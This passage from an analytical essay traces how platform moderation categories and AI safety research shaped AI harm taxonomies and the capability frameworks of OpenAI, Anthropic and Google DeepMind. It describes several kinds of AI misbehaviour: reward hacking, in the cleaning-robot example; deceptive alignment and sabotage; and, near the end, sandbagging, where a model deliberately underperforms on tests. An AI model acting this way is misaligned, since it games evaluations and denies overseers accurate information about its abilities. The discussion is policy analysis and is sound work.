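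GIFCT widened the database in two stages. After the Christchurch attacker livestreamed his killings in March 2019, it let members share hashes of footage made by attackers or their accomplices, provided GIFCT had formally declared an incident. After the 2021 review, it added attackers' manifestos, publications that carry a terrorist group's branding, and links to such material. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) accepts content that comes from an entity on the UN list, comes from an attacker in a declared incident, or meets a set of behavioural criteria.

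The wider rules require more judgement than the UN list. Anyone can check whether a group is on the list, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a video glorifies an attack or reports on it. GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* says that the organisation now relies on no single definition, and members can record objections to a hash. Outsiders find it harder to object, because nobody can turn a hash back into the original picture.

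More companies are using these categories. Seven joined GIFCT in 2025, including Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). In November 2026 GIFCT had 44 member companies, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chaired its operating board (GIFCT, 2026). The database had 408,000 items in 2024 (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2024*). AI developers have also reused platform categories in their own rules for language models.

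### Published rules and the right to appeal

Until April 2018, Facebook did not publish its detailed rules or let users appeal the removal of individual posts. The next month, a group of civil liberties organisations and academics issued the Santa Clara Principles, asking platforms to publish figures on what they remove, tell each affected user which rule the post broke, and offer an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. A 2021 revision added requests, including that platforms disclose governments' part in removals. Several large platforms endorsed the principles, but no one could enforce them. The principles cover how a company applies its rules and give users no vote on what those rules should be.

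In 2020 Facebook set up the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts who review its decisions on posts. The company picked four co-chairs and then chose the other initial members with them. The Board now selects new members, and the trustees of the fund that pays for it formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees cannot dismiss them for their rulings. The Board makes its decisions independently, but the fund's money comes from Meta, as the company is now called.

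Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to the rules, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may refuse. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals and the Board had decided 20 cases, overruling the company in 14 of them. Because the Board decides so few cases, its influence depends mostly on its recommendations.

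The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021, of which 74% were complete, in progress or, according to Meta, already its practice. The Board has evidently had some effect, since Meta began to label AI-generated content on its advice. But the 74% is a generous measure of compliance, because Meta may have changed nothing in response to the recommendations it said it already followed.

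The European Union legally requires platforms to let users appeal moderation decisions. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024, requires a platform to give users reasons when it removes a post. Users then have at least six months to complain for free, and the platform may not decide complaints by software alone. They can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind the platform. Platforms must publish regular reports on their moderation, and the largest ones must also assess the risks their services create. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had breached the act because users who appealed could not explain their case or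 submit evidence.

The Act gives users much stronger rights than the Santa Clara Principles, but it lets companies write their own rules for lawful speech. A user whose post is removed can argue that it did not break the company's rule against hate speech, but if the company repeals that rule, there is no removal to appeal.

### Meta's change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its policy on hateful conduct. InnovationAus reported that the company dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property". Meta also said it would stop scanning its platforms for less severe violations and use automated systems only for material such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Meta could let users call homosexuality an illness without consulting anyone outside the company, whereas the American Psychiatric Association had needed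 committees, a vote of its trustees and a ballot of its members to decide that it was not one.

Meta gave two main reasons. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the company was removing too much harmless content and estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. He also argued that immigration and gender were subjects of ordinary political debate, and that people should be able to say on Facebook what they could say on television or in Congress.

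The error rate is a good reason to scan less or to require more certainty before removing content, but not to change the definition of hateful conduct, because a moderator who correctly applied the old rule against calling gay people mentally ill was not making a mistake. That part of the change rests on the argument about political debate, which is a value judgement. Meta was entitled to make it. Meta had also chosen the stricter rules it withdrew, so critics who say that a company should not decide such things alone would have to say the same about those rules.

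The Oversight Board responded in April 2025 that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* reported. The Board made 17 recommendations. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it asked Meta to assess how the new policy affected human rights and whether less automated detection would do more damage in countries at war or in crisis.

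Some of the Board's rulings on individual posts favored Meta. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*, the Board let the company leave up two videos that misgendered trans people, one of a woman confronted in a bathroom and the other of an athlete winning a race. Some members dissented, arguing that Meta's separate policy on bullying still prohibited targeted misgendering, The Advocate reported. But the Board asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy, a term that the advocacy group GLAAD says opponents of trans equality use to present being trans as an ideology. The Board wrote that "for rules to be legitimate, Meta must frame them neutrally", as quoted in PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025).

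In its *Multiple Case Decision*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take down two anti-immigrant posts, from Poland and Germany, but its members disagreed about what counts as harm. Most thought that Meta could consider the accumulated effect of many hateful posts on its platforms, even if no single post led to violence. A minority would have allowed removal only for incitement to likely and imminent violence or discrimination. The majority's view lets platforms act against harms that build up slowly, but it is much harder to test, because no one can trace an accumulated effect to a particular post.

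Meta agreed to comply with the Board's rulings and to respond to its recommendations within 60 days, according to News Sniffer's *Meta ‘hastily’ changed moderation policy with little regard to impact*. The Board could therefore require Meta to delete two posts, but not to restore the old policy.

In May 2025 Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half in a single quarter, while bullying and harassment had become slightly more common. The drop in mistakes supports Kaplan's first argument. But Meta measures the prevalence of hateful conduct by counting views of posts that break its current rules. Those rules no longer prohibit posts calling gay people mentally ill, so an increase in such posts would not raise the count.

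## The first lists of harms from language models, 2016 to 2023

The early lists of AI harms drew on platform rules and two kinds of research. Some researchers studied accidents, in which a machine-learning system does something its designer did not want, and others studied the damage such systems do to particular groups and to society. When OpenAI and Meta built filters for language models in 2022 and 2023, they chose categories much like those in the platform rules.

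### Accidents and misaligned goals

Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote the best-known early list of accidents, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper defines an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". It reviews earlier research, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) puts at 170 papers, and sorts the problems by where in the design process things go wrong.

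"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designer rewards the robot only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase to finish sooner (a negative side effect). If the designer rewards it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). Even a designer who knows the right objective may be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers but not phones, and it can't ask the staff about every object, so the designer needs a way to supervise it with limited checking (scalable oversight). A robot that experiments with mopping may put a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

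Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising a system for gaining influence, an early version of the worry about power-seeking. They looked at a measure called empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and the future state of its surroundings. Roughly, it measures how precisely the agent could control what happens next, so an agent locked in a room has less empowerment than one with a key. But the measure ignores the size of the effect. An agent with a button that cuts off power to a million homes can either press it or not, so the button adds at most one bit of empowerment, the same as a light switch. They concluded that the penalty would not work without changes to the measure.

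The list was deliberately narrow. Its authors supported work on fairness, privacy and security but left it to others. They also avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

### Harm to groups and to society

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had grown too big. The paper lists four authors, one of them as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's slides for a talk of the same title (2021) name Margaret Mitchell and three more co-workers. Gebru and Mitchell led an AI ethics team at Google, which had asked its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. Gebru left in December 2020, saying that Google had fired her, while Google said that she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, citing breaches of its code of conduct.

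*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender and colleagues, reviews existing research and reports no new experiments. UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) called it the first exhaustive review of the literature on the risks of large language models. Bender and colleagues begin with the energy that training consumes. They then argue that text from the internet overrepresents younger people and rich countries, so models learn the views of those who already dominate. They also warn that readers may take fluent text as meaningful when nobody meant anything by it. Throughout, they ask who is harmed and who benefits. People in the Maldives, for example, may lose their homes to rising seas, while developers build ever larger models for English but none of comparable size for Dhivehi, the language of the islands.

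DeepMind, Google's sister company at the time, produced a more formal list. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, describe 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- leaks and correct guesses of private information
- misinformation
- malicious use
- harms from conversation with a human-like system, including manipulation
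- environmental and economic harms

The 2021 report had 23 authors, all of whom worked at DeepMind, a few of them also at universities. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version of the report, explains the method. DeepMind's researchers held workshops to identify risks, then searched academic literature, policy papers and news reports for anything they had missed. They labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", depending on whether anyone had seen it in a language model. The 2021 report calls for dialogue with affected communities, but the workshops were internal. The report also leaves out risks that depend on superintelligence or on abilities several years away.

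Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) based the taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* entirely on published work. The team, most of whom worked at Google, grouped the harms in 172 papers and frameworks under five headings. Representational harms demean a group, allocative harms deny it resources or opportunities, and quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people than for others. The other two are interpersonal harms, such as harassment, and harms to social systems. Where terms overlapped, the team generally kept the one other researchers used most. The taxonomy therefore summarizes the field in 2022 well, but it is a poor guide to harms that few people had studied.

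### Platform categories move into AI

*26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from the American research institute Ai2, includes a typology of harmful online content with four main groups: hate and harassment, self-inflicted harm, ideological harm such as extremism, and exploitation. These groups would cover most of what the first AI filters screened for.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's filter, which uses five categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It divides three of these by severity. A hateful call for violence is H2 and a derogatory stereotype is H1. A neutral mention of a group, or hate speech quoted in order to comment on it, is H0 and passes.

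Like Facebook's rule-writers, the eight authors found that vague instructions produced inconsistent labels, which made the model harder to train. They regularly discussed borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. They also had to find enough rule-breaking examples, since only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm. In one experiment, 3.4% of randomly chosen samples broke any rule, against about 40% when they picked samples that the current filter had flagged or could not classify confidently.

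Markov and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their list to fit data that came largely from an American context, and that their category for illegal sexual acts most closely follows US law. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English. An early version of the filter classified the phrase "black women." as hateful. Using 69,000 artificial examples, they reduced such errors but could not eliminate them.

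Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) call moderation tools for online content "a reasonable starting point" for AI filters, but object that they enforced fixed policies and did not distinguish a user's request from a chatbot's answer. Their sample taxonomy has six categories that developers commonly considered: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Some of the rules are easy to apply but rather crude. For example, if a user expresses an intention to harm themselves, even a supportive answer fails unless it links to health resources.

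Developers could change the list of categories, and Meta trained the model to follow the edited list. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the instructions and changed the correct label from "unsafe" to "safe". A request for help with making illegal drugs therefore counts as safe if no category on the developer's list covers it.

### What crowdworkers took "harmless" to mean

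Anthropic wanted its models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and it began with crowdworkers' judgments rather than a list of harms. It hired American crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving. After each message, the worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic trained a preference model to predict these choices, then trained the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scored as less harmful.

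Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, likewise left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. Still, the workers' instructions asked for "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" answers and gave sample topics, and a later message suggested that a select group treat factual errors about important matters as harmful.

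Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 workers, of whom 115 completed a survey about themselves. Of these, 94 were white, 10 were Black and one was Hispanic, and none gave an age under 25. Nearly two-thirds had a college degree, about twice the share among American adults. About 50 of the workers carried out some 80% of the attacks. In the project Bai and colleagues describe, roughly 20 people at first produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic chose its regular workers from this group by the quality of their writing, not by whether they agreed with others about harm.

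Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers often disagreed. They preferred the same answer in about 63% of comparisons, which covered helpfulness as well as harm. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so this corresponds to a kappa of about (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.26, close to the psychiatrists' 0.28 for major depression.

In a separate check, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate how successfully each of 1,000 attacks had made the chatbot say something bad, then compared those ratings with the attacker's own. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.32 on a five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

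Anthropic had a reasonable case for leaving harm undefined. Bai and colleagues hoped that a variety of judgements would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Ganguli and colleagues later asked reviewers to sort the attacks using 20 topic tags, drawn partly from earlier research and industry moderation guidelines. "Other" was among the common choices, so a fixed list would have missed some of the attacks. But an undefined standard is hard to challenge. A user who disagrees with Llama Guard can at least read the rule, whereas Anthropic's preference model gave a score without naming a category.

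Google used a similar workforce. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early Google chatbot, reports that 116 people from a US pool annotated the chatbot's answers for safety. It acknowledges that the crowdworkers may not reflect the chatbot's users. Recruitment later became more deliberate. In *STAR* (2024), 24% of the people who attacked models and labelled the results were Black, but all the participants lived in the United States.

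The workers' choices also shaped Meta's filter. Inan and colleagues took the opening prompts from Anthropic's conversations, generated new answers with a Llama model, and had Meta's own experts label both under the six categories. Of the 13,997 prompts, 3,915 concerned criminal planning but only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm. The American crowdworkers who wrote the prompts earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations on Mechanical Turk. The counts reflect what they thought of trying, not how often real users need help.

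### Why platform categories spread

A company needs thousands of labeled examples to train a filter, so a category is much easier to use if an annotator can judge it from the text alone. The early lists differ greatly in how far their categories allow this.

| Harm | An early list that includes it | What an annotator would need | In the first Llama Guard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Markov and colleagues | The text | Yes |
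| Leaked private data | Weidinger and colleagues | The text, and sometimes proof that the data are real | No |
| False medical information | Weidinger and colleagues | The text and medical knowledge | No |
| Worse service in some languages | Weidinger and colleagues | Many answers in each language | No |
| Environmental damage | Bender and colleagues | Energy records | No |
| Reward hacking | Amodei and colleagues | The designer's intention and the system's conduct | No |

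The harms at the bottom of the table stayed out of filters because they are hard to label. An annotator can't tell from a model's answer how much electricity the model uses, for example. Markov and colleagues considered DeepMind's taxonomy more rigorous than earlier work, but found little research on using such lists in real products.

Ease of detection doesn't fully explain which harms made the lists, though. Neither OpenAI's five categories nor Meta's six included privacy, even though private data are fairly easy to find. Ganguli and colleagues used a simple text-matching rule to remove possible cases from their public dataset. OpenAI kept harassment on its list even though it was hard to detect. The company's filter scored 0.62 on harassment and 0.97 on sexual content, where 1 is perfect, and the company held the harassment category back from its public service for further work. It also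 listed self-harm, for which it had so few examples that it used GPT-3 to write some.

Companies evidently worked on difficult categories when they already thought them necessary. Markov and colleagues mention customers who wanted to reduce "brand risk", and an advertiser on Facebook would have had much the same concern. Most likely, many harms were left out because they were hard to label, and commercial needs and the habits of content moderation influenced the choice among the rest.

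The research on accidents also spread, but among people who train models. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 list, worked on both of Anthropic's 2022 papers. Bai and colleagues describe some failures of their own training as a form of reward hacking. Anthropic thus used the accident research to understand what went wrong in training, while crowdworkers decided which answers were harmful.

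### The 2023 dispute over present and future harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*. The paper's four listed authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harm that companies were already causing, such as worker exploitation and the concentration of power. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

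The critics had evidence for the harms they cared about. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, cite a test in which GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Critics also argued that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound more powerful and shifts blame from the people who deploy a system to the system itself. The best reply is that waiting for the first victims is a bad rule if a harm is irreversible, because the evidence may come too late. DeepMind partly accepted this. Its list, published five years ago, included risks that nobody had yet observed but left out those that depended on abilities then several years away.

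People who gave priority to future harms argued that even a small chance of extinction would outweigh most other dangers, and that precautions take years to develop. Critics can answer that nobody can test a claim about a system that doesn't exist. If severity alone sets priorities, an imagined disaster will outrank every harm to a real person, however weak the evidence for it. Amodei and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem in 2016 by choosing accidents that researchers could study in existing systems.

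Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that societies can manage several risks at once. Some research supports this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* matches three of the 2016 problems to real cases, and Markov and colleagues suggest that content filters could eventually help make very capable systems reliable. Work on one set of harms can therefore help with the other, but money and attention are harder to share. For example, a regulator with ten inspectors must still decide whether they examine biased hiring software or tests for loss of control.

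Neither side had much influence on the filters of 2023. Llama Guard had no category for the environmental and labour harms that Bender and her co-authors stressed, or for loss of control.

### What replaced the early lists

Inan and colleagues note that OpenAI's moderation service had grown to eleven categories by the time Meta released Llama Guard. Meta later replaced Llama Guard's six categories with a taxonomy based on the MLCommons consortium's. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small labelling model that operators can steer with their own policies, which takes Llama Guard's adjustable list further.

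Anthropic was quite early to move away from using "harm" without a definition. In December 2022 it published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces crowdworkers' judgments of which answer is more harmful with a model's judgments based on written principles. Anyone could then read the principles, although Anthropic's researchers had chosen them.

Researchers also widened the idea of safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recounts the 2016 accident problems and notes that a later survey adds monitoring and effects on wider systems. In 2023, companies began writing separate capability frameworks for the most severe dangers, because a filter that labels one answer at a time cannot measure what a model can do.

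## How AI companies chose which catastrophic dangers to track

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company wrote its capability framework voluntarily and drew up its own list of dangers. The early lists had at most four main categories, so what each company left out mattered a great deal.

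### From threat to safeguard

A capability framework starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use an AI model to cause a catastrophe, or how the AI model could cause one itself. The company then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious, and designs tests to show whether a model has reached it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards.

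One biological weapons threat in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that a terrorist with only basic scientific training makes a known biological agent. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives such a person meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way around refusals. OpenAI runs automated tests first and can add slower studies, such as laboratory experiments, if it needs more evidence.

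Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use, or restrict access to trusted users. It must also protect the model from theft. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent or could do all the work without human help. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

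A model first reached a Critical threshold in 2026, for cyberattacks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release. The threshold evidently affected what the company did, but some work on Astra continued throughout, and OpenAI itself judged which controls were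 adequate.

### How the lists changed

Anthropic's first policy set levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. One trigger was autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered called for stronger safeguards. The revised policy required stronger safeguards for models that could help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out AI research on their own (Anthropic, 2024).

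OpenAI (2023) began with four categories: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It described them as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It also called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and assigned its Preparedness team to look for "unknown unknowns".

Google DeepMind used a similar method for its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Its researchers identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm and worked out the minimum abilities it would need. They called these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) widened biological weapons to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, stopped listing autonomy as a separate domain, and added deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

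| Date | Company | Dangers with their own thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, autonomy |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | CBRN weapons, AI research |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, deceptive alignment |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
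| July 2026 | Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research |

The lists overlap a good deal, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because the companies read one another's work. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria and Anthropic's with providing a model for its reports. The main exception to the overlap was persuasion, which, of the versions in the table, only OpenAI's from December 2023 includes.

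Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has been in force since 8 July 2026. OpenAI still applies version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, but it wrote in August 2026 that it needed a broader approach and would revise the document.

Anthropic's current policy is less binding than its first. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise that Anthropic will follow the recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. The company still commits to delaying a highly capable model in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and it may also pause for any other reason. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general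 release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### OpenAI's five criteria

In April 2025 OpenAI published the criteria a risk must meet to become a Tracked Category, which it measures at every release the framework covers. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For example, a fraud that cost each victim $1,000 would need 200 million victims to cause $200 billion in losses. Anthropic's policy gives no figures and describes catastrophic risk in terms of existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

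OpenAI did not publish a score for each danger on each criterion, but it defined the criteria clearly enough that readers can apply them to biological weapons, which it kept, and persuasion, which it removed.

OpenAI counts a risk as **plausible** only if it can identify a chain of causes leading from an AI model to severe harm. The chain for biological weapons is short. A model helps someone solve the laboratory problems that would otherwise have stopped them. Some people may already be trying to use models this way. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that the company had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported such work, though this does not show that anyone would have succeeded. For persuasion, OpenAI described part of the chain in 2023, when it wrote that a highly persuasive model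 could "dramatically affect elections". It is easy to imagine a manipulated election leading to thousands of deaths, but the steps are hard to specify.

**Measurable.** Tests must closely track the potential for harm. Questions about laboratory work do so only roughly, because answering them correctly is not the same as building a working weapon. Persuasion can be measured on a small scale. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But no laboratory experiment can show how a model would affect a national election. OpenAI's 2023 threshold for High persuasion was content as effective as a "country-wide change agent", an effect that would be difficult to test against a comparison group.

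Biological weapons easily meet the severity criterion, since OpenAI estimates that a new agent could kill millions. Persuasion meets it only at the extreme. A model that writes as well as a newspaper columnist probably falls short. But in 2023 OpenAI set its Critical level for persuasion at a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and it called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

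To count as **net new**, an outcome must have been out of reach with the tools of 2021, at least on that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. Expert teams could already make biological weapons, but the danger qualifies because AI could extend that ability to novices. The same reasoning supports tracking persuasion. Propaganda is old, but OpenAI said in 2023 that a model could produce persuasive content at almost no cost.

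The harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it has started to spread, but voters who believed a lie can learn the truth and choose differently next time, unless the people they elected prevent them from doing so.

Biological weapons meet all five criteria, with some doubt about measurement. Persuasion does poorly when judged by the models of 2025, but much better at the level OpenAI had called Critical. The Critical level is the fairer standard, since the framework exists to prepare for abilities that models do not yet have.

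### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI wrote that its framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws that help people trace where AI-generated content came from. The company replaced a test that could delay a model's release with measures that apply mostly after release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists these measures as the company's Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

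The removal also split up the tests for deception, which OpenAI had included under persuasion in 2023. The new framework treats deception as one way a model might undermine its safeguards. Undermining safeguards is a Research Category, a danger that OpenAI studies but does not give its own High and Critical thresholds. The framework therefore still covers a model that deceives its developers, while the usage rules cover one that helps a campaign deceive voters.

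In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the update. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular purpose. He was otherwise pleased that OpenAI had updated the document.

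The most detailed criticism came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought the only technical ground for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he traced to Meta. He accepted the reasoning behind that requirement, that a company can wait if it can repair the damage later. But he argued that persuasion could prevent that repair, because people whom a model had convinced would not want to undo what it had done. This is a good objection to leaving out the Critical level of persuasion, but it is weaker for ordinary propaganda, which has opponents who were never convinced.

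There are good reasons to keep the list short, though. Each Tracked Category needs a threat model, tests that keep up with new models, and safeguards that someone has checked. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and it lengthened the interval to six. With more categories, a company would probably test each one less well. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than a chemical attack, so terms of service seemed a reasonable way to deal with it. Refusing all persuasive writing would also stop a model from drafting advertisements or job applications, while refusing to help with pathogens affects very few users.

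That defence works only if the company's other procedures catch what the framework leaves out. Ten days after publishing the new version, OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The old persuasion category might not have caught the problem, because its tests measured how well a model changes people's minds rather than whether it flatters them. But the episode showed that a harm that didn't meet the framework's criteria could also get through the rest of OpenAI's release process. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, and OpenAI now covers it in a separate Frontier Governance Framework.

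### Whether a danger must be measurable

A threshold is hard to enforce without a test, because executives under pressure to release a model can always decide that it has not crossed the threshold. OpenAI therefore has good reason to want a measurement before it makes a rule that can stop a launch.

The lack of a test for a capability doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its Research Categories partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information. A better reason was that a would-be bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment that no chatbot can supply. OpenAI made autonomous replication a Research Category because it considered the relevant threat models immature. Mowshowitz objected that results from a new benchmark, RepliBench, had just suggested that models were close to having the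 ability.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is the most awkward case. Suppose OpenAI treats a score of 70 out of 100 on a biology test as a sign of High ability, and a model that could score 85 deliberately scores 60. The model would then be wrongly rated below High. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a Research Category, but every measurement in its Tracked Categories is reliable only if the model isn't sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either finding ways to draw out the model's full ability or assuming a cautious upper limit on it. The second option is sensible, but it relies on judgement instead of measurement.

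OpenAI kept AI self-improvement on its list, though it did not apply the criterion to it very strictly. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against a 2024 baseline. Mowshowitz noted that the choice of year matters, since models in April 2025 were already close to that threshold against a 2021 baseline. One sign of the Critical level is that OpenAI progresses five times as fast as in 2024, or about one generation every four weeks, for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that a company waiting for that sign would advance at least three generations before it was sure. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, a superhuman research agent, so it need not wait that long.

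Anthropic kept a similar category and has struggled to define it. Its first policy relied on tests chosen in advance, but it dropped that requirement in October 2024 because such tests "may miss emerging risks" or indicate danger too early. The company must now argue from all the available evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

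Anthropic has rewritten this threshold twice since then. A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, a year's progress is ninefold (3 × 3), and at double speed it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). If automation speeds research up while something else slows it down by the same amount, the overall pace stays constant and this part of the threshold is not met. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

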